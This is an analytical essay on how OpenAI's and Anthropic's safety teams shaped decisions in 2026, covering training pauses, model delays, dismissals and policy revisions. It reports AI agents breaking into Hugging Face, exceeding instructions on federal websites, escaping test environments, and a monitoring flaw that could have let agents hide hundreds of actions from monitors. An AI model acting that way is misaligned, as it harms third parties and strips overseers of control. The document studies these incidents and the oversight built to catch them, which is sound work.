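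The early history of naval aviation supports part of OpenAI's decision. William Moffett opposed a separate corps for pilots and would probably have agreed with Chen that specialists should work alongside everyone else. But Moffett also had a bureau with its own money and a direct line to the Secretary of the Navy. OpenAI has merged its safety teams into research without announcing a protected budget for them or a direct line to the board.

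On the public evidence, the merger lowered the safety function's rank but may have increased its access to the work. It could still turn out to be a promotion if Glaese can set aside compute for safety research and keep it when a product team wants it, or if Jain and the subject leads go on to run major training projects. If Glaese's eventual successor is someone who rose through safety work, the post will have become part of a promotion path; otherwise, safety will be one more duty of a research manager.

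## OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in: slowed models, dismissals and a resignation

In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Over the next three months, OpenAI paused parts of its training more than once, shelved a model launch, and dismissed three safety researchers. Another member of the safety team resigned publicly. OpenAI had just put its safety teams under research, so these months were an early test of how much those teams could influence its decisions.

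| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI slowed or stopped | Reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The break-in | Some resumed fairly quickly, others one at a time |
| August 7 | Work on a model called Astra that did not meet new security rules | Astra might have Critical hacking ability | OpenAI had announced Astra by early September |
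| July to August | Two weeks of training on models meant for release | Time to strengthen security and monitoring | Training resumed |
| August | Its largest planned training run of this kind | It wanted more evidence of alignment | Still on hold on August 26 |
| September 25 | Training of its latest models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training resumed on October 1 |
| About October 1 | The launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed safety tests | OpenAI did not list it among its latest models in early November |

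### Slower training in August

OpenAI says that immediately after the break-in, it paused frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each remaining project before letting it resume.

On August 18 the company also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Work on customer products continued, so the pause delayed OpenAI's development more than it reduced immediate revenue.

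OpenAI and its executives explained the slowdown in different ways. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks, and that the company was strengthening its safety requirements accordingly. In an interview that Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cites, Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". According to The Deep View, he also said that the models were advancing faster than expected and that no single incident had led to the decision.

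These reasons are compatible, but the credit due to safety researchers depends on which one mattered most. If misalignment was the main reason, as the blogger thezvi suspects, the researchers who measured it probably helped change the training schedule. If the break-in was the main reason, the schedule changed because of an accident, after the researchers' warnings had failed to change it.

The order of events suggests that the accident prompted at least the earliest steps. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported this remark alongside the news that Astra might be dangerous, but OpenAI reached that conclusion about Astra only after the slowdown began.

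OpenAI did not say who ordered these pauses. Its top leaders clearly supported them, since Pachocki, the chief scientist, defended them to reporters and Altman defended them in his interview. It is much less clear whether anyone in the safety teams had proposed them.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The Astra delay looks most like the result of a rule, since it followed from the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High.

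Over a few days in early August, OpenAI tested Astra and consulted experts. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI said only that Astra might have crossed the threshold, though Forlini's report treats it as having done so. The next day, the company announced the finding and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so the government does not seem to have ordered the delay.

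OpenAI thus acted on a suspicion within a day, only about a week after it had divided the Preparedness team's work among subject leads and left the team without its own head. A written threshold can evidently have some effect even when the people who do the testing are losing rank.

However, OpenAI applied the rule loosely. It had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards, but it let some training and testing of Astra continue under the new controls. It may have considered those controls adequate. They were substantial, and OpenAI said they had delayed its research at great cost. But OpenAI both chose the standard and judged when it had met it. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* shows that OpenAI had announced the model by early September.

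Eleven days after the finding, OpenAI said it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version could well be stricter, since OpenAI wanted it to cover more of the training process. Still, a threshold is a weaker constraint if a company can rewrite it after reaching it. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. There is no sign that OpenAI used this exception in August.

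Under OpenAI's written rules, the Safety Advisory Group should have reviewed the test results and recommended what to do. OpenAI did not mention the group in either of its August statements. It may have left out the details of its internal process, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether executives followed the group's advice, went further or did less.

### A default to stop

OpenAI's new monitoring rules changed who could stop a training run. Automated monitors check for problems such as unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting one. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the run.

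This form of stop authority may work better than the general right NASA's staff supposedly had to halt an operation. An employee who uses a general right has to defend the interruption to colleagues. Under OpenAI's rule, the run stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false, so a junior safety researcher needs less courage and less rank.

The rule can only pause a misbehaving run, though. It gives the safety team no say in whether OpenAI starts the run or releases the finished model. It also works only if monitors catch the misbehavior. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety organization, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from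 being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Safety work also gained resources. Altman said the company had shifted a lot of compute and researchers to alignment and monitoring. OpenAI said monitoring would add 20%, but only to the inference compute used to run the monitored models. It also moved safety and alignment projects into the new secure environments before other research, so those projects could resume sooner.

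The Superalignment team had wanted this in 2023 and mostly failed to get it. But OpenAI again gave no amount. Its top leadership made the change after a serious failure, and no safety leader appears to have gained control of the chips, so Altman could presumably move them back just as easily.

### The September pause and the shelved launch

The pause that Reuters described in October began in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced it on September 25. The company had disclosed a few hours earlier that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said separately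 that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website.

In October, OpenAI linked the pause to an incident that September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. But the pause came on the same day as the embarrassing disclosures about government websites, so it also looks like a reaction to them. Both events probably mattered. If the internal error was the real cause, OpenAI was responding to a new safety failure, and the timing of the disclosures was a coincidence.

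OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, six days after the announcement. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that the company also resumed internal use of its most advanced models. OpenAI did not say who had judged the safeguards sufficient. It did not announce the restart until October 23, so for most of October the public had no good way to know the pause was over.

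A six-day pause may be reasonable if six days were enough to fix the problem. It does not show that anyone working on safety had to win a difficult argument, because the problem was concrete and most executives would want to fix it.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a product over something its own staff had measured. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI dropped the launch at about the same time because the model had failed the company's safety tests. The decision also lasted for some time. In early November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol among the company's latest models, but still listed the original GPT-6 version of Astra.

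The company had strong commercial reasons to launch. The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* mentions its planned public share sale and its competition with Anthropic, Chinese developers and makers of open-weight models. But since July, OpenAI had also had more commercial reason to wait. Another break-in just before the share sale could have cost it more than delaying the model, so an executive who cared only about the share price might also have canceled the launch.

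### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

On October 1, the day training resumed, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The dispute was about information they had allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organization. A week later, the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled anything sensitive, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

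OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say which information or policies.

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives the researchers' side. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

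The public evidence is too limited to show who was right. An AI company has good reasons to control what it shares about unfixed security flaws, even with trusted evaluators. People can also break a reasonable rule while doing valuable work. But OpenAI's explanation was vague, and staff who deal with evaluators needed to know what was allowed. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's communication about the case had made former colleagues afraid to work in previously normal ways.

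That fear could reduce the safety teams' influence even if OpenAI had a sound reason for the dismissals. An outside body can help low-ranking safety researchers get their findings taken seriously by checking them and publishing the result. Researchers who are nervous about talking to evaluators lose part of that support. Timnit Gebru's departure from Google had a similar effect on ethics staff elsewhere.

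The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. In November, OpenAI let in four organizations, including METR. But it had made that promise before the researchers wrote, so the letter may not have made any difference.

William Moffett used his standing to protect naval officers with unpopular ideas. OpenAI did not say whether the leaders of its safety teams supported or opposed the dismissals, or had any say in them. If they had no say, they lacked the control over their own staff's careers that is central to Rosen's account of how a specialty gains power.

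### David Robinson's case for nuclear-style safeguards

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic at the start of October. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and argued that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable. Trial and error relies on letting failures happen and then correcting them. This is quick and easy when a chatbot gives a silly answer, but it is a bad method when one failure could do lasting harm, because the company would learn too late.

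Robinson gave the company's failure to contain its AI during testing as an example. He described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices, but said that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. His complaint was therefore mainly about pace, which a more talented or higher-ranking safety team would not fix unless it could slow the launches.

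He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow, careful planning and several backup layers so that a single human mistake cannot cause a disaster. In August OpenAI had described new controls that would prevent one breach from giving a model internet access, but the configuration error in September, a single human mistake, gave a research model limited access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, so some of the other layers probably worked.

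Backups are much less useful if they can fail together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of three safeguards fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now add a 1% chance that a single fault disables all of them. The chance of a complete failure becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1%, eleven times as high. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the models that do the guarding resemble the models they guard, they could have the same blind spots, so counting the layers would overstate the protection.

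The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers understand a reactor's physics well and can run the same design for decades, while AI companies replace their models every few months and only partly understand how they work. A nuclear regulator can also order a plant to shut down. If an AI company copied the engineering without such a regulator, its executives would decide whether to stop.

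OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address much of what Robinson asked for, but not his objection to the speed of launches.

His resignation reflects one person's judgment, and people who quit are usually biased against their former employer. He was also responsible for transparency rather than for approving releases. But he criticized OpenAI after it had slowed down, so he knew about the pauses and still thought the company was moving too fast.

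### California's lawsuit and three state laws

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit came after all the slowdowns, so it did not cause them, although executives may have expected legal trouble since July. Elon Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony about OpenAI's board crisis, and California's might similarly reveal whether safety staff had warned of a break-in and who had read the warnings.

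The federal government was putting less pressure on the company. In the week of the September pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI itself asked for more regulation in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which called on governments to act urgently and require AI developers to secure their systems.

Three states had passed laws that could help safety staff inside AI companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does the most for them directly. As passed, it protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a serious danger or a violation of the law, a developer may not punish them for reporting it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company.

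Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns, and normally share the reports with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, a safety researcher could use this channel to reach the board without going through Jain, Glaese, Chen and Altman, which partly makes up for the longer reporting line that the July merger created.

SB 53 does not list private evaluators such as METR among its recipients. An employee dismissed for what they told an evaluator would therefore have a weaker claim under this law than one who had gone to the attorney general. Legislators may have wanted to protect trade secrets, but the gap matters at a company whose staff work closely with outside testers.

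SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The definition mostly covers events involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so it might not include a break-in that only exposed data. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report such incidents within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers, a financial news site. A short deadline could give safety staff slightly more influence, because executives need someone to tell them quickly whether an incident counts and can't easily put off the answer until after a launch.

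Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state. Audits could help staff whose managers ignore them, provided the auditors can see internal recommendations as well as finished reports. They would add little if executives chose what the auditors saw.

Another part of SB 53 makes it harder to tell whether a company is following its own rules or responding to outside pressure. A large developer can face a civil penalty for breaking the safety framework it published under the law. OpenAI may therefore have had a legal reason, as well as its own commitment, to take the Critical threshold seriously. The threat was modest, though, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used just to investigate the break-in had probably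 cost $4 million to $15 million.

None of the three laws gives safety staff a promotion path or the right to stop a launch.

### Rule, scandal or influence

The break-in explains more of the slowdown than anything else. OpenAI had long known that its models were getting better at hacking, but it imposed the toughest controls only after those models had attacked another company. The incident probably affected the threshold decision too. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models, and evaluators who have just learned this have good reason to rate the next model more cautiously. Without the break-in, Astra might have received another High rating on the same test results.

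The threshold still made a difference because it determined which model OpenAI would restrict and gave outsiders a commitment they could hold executives to. Without such a rule, a company might have fixed the faulty test environment after an accident and carried on with Astra as planned. The rule had less influence on how long the restrictions should last, because OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

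OpenAI's safety staff probably ran the evaluations of Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. If so, their tests changed at least one development schedule and one release. But Altman said he thought it was a good time to slow down, and there is no public record of a safety leader asking for a delay he opposed. His own commitment and the safety teams' influence would therefore have led to the same decisions.

Internal status doesn't explain these events well. Between July and October, OpenAI moved its safety teams lower in the company, left Preparedness without its own head and dismissed three safety researchers. If rank had been the main cause of safety decisions, the company should have become less cautious over those months, but in several respects it became more cautious.

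## Anthropic: safety researchers who run the company

OpenAI's safety teams had to persuade executives whose main job was to build and sell models. Anthropic is a different case, because people who had worked on AI safety founded the company and still run it. They left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop its early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He had also worked on the risks of AI since 2016, he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

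If internal status gives safety researchers influence, Anthropic should be unusually willing to delay or withhold a model. In 2026 it did both, but it also dropped its strictest safety promise. The same few people seem to have been responsible for all of these decisions.

### Founders in the top safety post

Anthropic's main safety post is Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. At least two founders have held the post. Sam McCandlish held it until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over. Kaplan is best known for research on how models improve with more data and compute, so he has the kind of credentials Rosen thought a sponsor needed. Colleagues who disagree with him can't easily claim he doesn't understand how to build models.

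Both founders, like Shane Legg at DeepMind, had high status from the start, and neither reached the post by rising through a safety team at Anthropic. There is no well-known example of someone who joined Anthropic as a junior safety researcher and went on to control training or releases. The company is only about six years old, so this may change.

There is little public evidence on whether Anthropic pays or promotes safety researchers better than other staff. The evidence on compute is only slightly better. Anthropic's early rules for testing models included using 1% of compute for elicitation (trying to draw out everything a model can do). In October 2024 the company replaced this and other specific numbers with general requirements. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the Responsible Scaling Officer oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" but specifies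 no amount. OpenAI's promise of 20% of compute to its Superalignment team failed partly because nobody had defined it, and "sufficient" is even vaguer. The vagueness probably does less harm at Anthropic because a founder interprets the word.

Safety work still has to compete for resources at Anthropic. The company publishes a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly to push through work that it admits can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". According to the Roadmap, many of the goals require cooperation across departments and reporting lines.

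In fall 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to alignment and security work indefinitely, and then more than 100 others to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that they came from the teams that train and run its models. The US Navy had similarly sent battleship officers to learn about aviation, but those officers could then command a carrier. Anthropic does not seem to have announced a comparable reward. Unless safety work helps these engineers get promoted, some may treat it as an interruption to their careers.

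### How a safety finding reaches a decision

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on December 2. Every three to six months, safety specialists assess the company's models and draft a Risk Report. Other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company can go ahead with its training and release plans.

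The officer also approves relevant decisions between reports and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer therefore has considerably more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only recommend what to do about a release. But Anthropic does not specify in the policy what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who can remove the officer. The officer's power to block a decision may therefore depend on being a founder whom the chief executive needs to keep.

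The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 as a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, and gave them the right to elect some of the directors and eventually a majority of the board. It also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change these arrangements without the trustees' consent. The Trust has chosen directors including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, who runs a software company. Directors like these can bring independent judgment, but their seats are not posts that safety researchers get promoted to.

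In one situation, the board and the Trust must both approve a report before the company can proceed. This applies when the argument that Anthropic's models add little risk, given what other developers are doing, plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. A veto is useful here because a company in a race can easily persuade itself that stopping would achieve nothing. But the policy is unclear about who judges whether the argument plays a major role. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgment, they can decide whether they need anyone else's approval.

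Employees can raise safety concerns without going through their managers. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets an update on these reports every quarter. If a complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, the people who can receive it must include a board member. At least 200 employees also see the full Risk Report. Anthropic promises not to use agreements that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns, as OpenAI's exit terms did until May 2024.

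### A looser policy

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023. Some changes made it stricter, but the most important one made it looser.

| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements to a model instead of three | A new threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | A new threshold for helping state weapons programs |
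| May 2025 | Security measures at one safety level need not stop sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | No promise to meet a fixed safety standard regardless of competitors | Regular Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| April 2026 | | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see full Risk Reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from the public version |

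The timing of some changes made critics suspicious. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic relaxed its rule on insiders about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. The rule was part of AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model to need. Anthropic argued that protection against such insiders was unnecessary at that level because the main danger was people misusing the model, rather than an employee stealing it.

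The change in February 2026 was much larger. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models.

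Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it is about to build a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's own are weaker. But the company acknowledges that it would often lack the information to know whether it was in either situation.

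In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic concludes that the policy now relies mainly on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, blamed the AI companies for the race they cite as an excuse. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

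Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it weakens the case for status. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes together, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic followed a similar procedure in February, its most senior safety official supported dropping the promise. Kaplan may have been right that pausing alone was dangerous, but his rank did not preserve the promise. Some bank risk officers had also come to favor more risk as they gained standing among executives.

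### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned on February 9, 2026, about two weeks before the new policy came out. In a public letter, Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and other connected crises. Sharma also wrote of having repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and said that people at Anthropic constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most".

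The letter is weak evidence about any particular decision, because Sharma did not name one. Sharma may have known that the policy was about to change, but did not mention it in the letter. Sharma also described the same difficulty in themselves and in society, and mentioned wanting to study poetry, so the letter was not simply a protest against Anthropic. Still, Sharma led a safety team at a company run by people who shared many of the same concerns, and evidently that did not remove the pressure.

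Anthropic thanked Sharma for the research and told CNN that Sharma had not been its head of safety or in charge of its safeguards more broadly. That was a fair correction to some of the headlines. It also shows that a team leader at Anthropic can rank far below the founders, who get most of the attention when people describe the company as run by safety researchers.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

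In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Two months later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

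The danger seems to have been real, though perhaps narrower than the publicity suggested. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

No written threshold seems to have required Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and the automation of research, but not hacking. The published list of revisions does not mention Anthropic removing a hacking threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did have one, which OpenAI used when it delayed Astra in August. Anthropic's leaders therefore appear to have restricted Mythos on their own judgment, presumably with advice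 from the staff who had tested it.

Anthropic paid less attention to a rule it already had. Its policy at the time required it to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model affected its latest Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company failed to do this on time. Anthropic revised the rules for such updates in May. Publishing a document late is minor compared with releasing a dangerous model, but it suggests that the company's caution depended more on its leaders than on its procedures.

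The restriction also had commercial benefits. Anthropic gave up some revenue for two months but gained publicity for the model and closer relations with organizations that might become large customers. Executives who cared only about money might still have released the model widely, because competitors were not far behind. The decision is therefore some evidence of real caution, but it doesn't show who at Anthropic was being cautious.

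### From Coxon's resignation to a delayed model

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

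Staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) considered this the main difference from earlier resignations. Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that one of them, Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science, said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet.

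Hubinger evidently had enough standing to criticize Anthropic in public while working there, a few weeks before OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers. But although he was in charge of alignment research and thought the company was gambling with people's lives, Anthropic was still training more capable models. He didn't have enough influence to change that plan, or at least not yet.

Amodei called for the industry to slow down within about a week of Coxon's resignation. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave the speed of recent progress as one reason for changing his mind. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in those days, to which the chief executives' statements also contributed. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing, but he is unlikely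 to have been its only cause, because Amodei had been thinking about these risks for years.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the files someone would have to steal to copy a model. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited internal use of one model while testing continued.

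Under the third measure, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this a "first small step" (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, whereas OpenAI's slowdowns followed a break-in by its own agents. But Anthropic had announced in the summer that its models had also escaped from test environments and reached real computer systems. It paused some evaluations then. The training delay came months later, in November, so it looks more like a precaution than an emergency response.

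A written threshold may have played some part in Anthropic's decision to delay training. One trigger for the company's threshold on automated research is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automation is a plausible cause and the acceleration seems likely to continue. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in early November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The policy's baseline is progress before AI contributed much to research, so METR's estimate does not settle whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, adds that the company activated part of the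 policy later that month. But the policy did not require a six-week delay, and Amodei presented it as voluntary.

### How much the delay achieved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. It used a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development, which can estimate how much a policy would delay each milestone. The forecasters assumed that Anthropic would postpone the large training run but continue its other research. Better methods would then make up most of the lost time. The range of results was wide, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the estimate was slightly too low.

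The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it as progress accelerated. Lifland's group estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed 14 days because each new AI model helps build the next, so the waits add up. It stays fairly small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

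These figures all come from one speculative model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also measure only lost time, not what Anthropic does with it. If six weeks of work made the model much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk more than a figure of two or three days' worth of progress suggests.

Amodei argued that six weeks was substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He conceded that continued research would recover some of the delay, "but far from all". The commercial cost could be larger than the effect on dangerous capabilities, since a customer may switch to whichever company has the better model that month. But if the delay cost Anthropic little, it is weak evidence of the power of anyone who asked for it.

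### Status, the founders' views and the market

Safety researchers seem to have higher status at Anthropic than at OpenAI. A founder holds the top safety post, employees can criticize the company without losing their jobs, and engineers have moved from building models to making them safer. None of this shows that their status caused the decisions. There is no public example of safety staff who were not founders persuading reluctant founders to delay a model.

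*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, comes closest to showing that employees put pressure on leadership. In it, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The statement came about two months before Amodei's first essay and used a similar phrase, so employees may have helped to convince him. But they worked for several companies, and they asked for tools to slow the whole industry, not for Anthropic to postpone a training run by itself.

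The founders' own views explain Anthropic's decisions better than the status of its safety researchers does. In February its leaders thought it was unwise to promise to stop regardless of competitors. By November they thought some slowing down was necessary even if competitors continued. The status of safety researchers probably did not fall and then rise again in those nine months, but Amodei has explained that he changed his mind as progress accelerated. He still believes that building AI carefully is better than leaving it to others, so the two decisions are less contradictory than they look.

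This is what one would expect if the commitment of top leaders mattered most. The staff could still matter, because Amodei had to learn from somebody how well the models behaved, and the people who told him probably included alignment researchers. But he already agreed with much of what they wanted, and similar advice might have achieved less at a company with a different chief executive.

Caution also suits Anthropic's market position. Amodei says many people joined the company because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. He calls the resulting competition a "Race to the Top". If he is right, researchers can reward a lab's caution by choosing to work there, even when no safety researcher holds a senior post. Customers may reward it too. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused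 the Pentagon's terms, according to Atlas Daily.

Investors did not punish the November delay either. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares began trading on November 19. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the price had fallen below the $83 offering price the week before Amodei's announcement. On the day of the announcement, the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45. One day's trading is poor evidence of investors' views on safety, because other news could have moved the price. Executives also could not have known how the market would react.

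The timing also made the delay easier for Anthropic, which had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier and so had new models to sell while it held back others. But large customers like predictable releases, and Rojas points out that Google and OpenAI were still updating their models often. A company that cared only about its reputation could have announced something less disruptive than a six-week delay and the transfer of more than 100 engineers.

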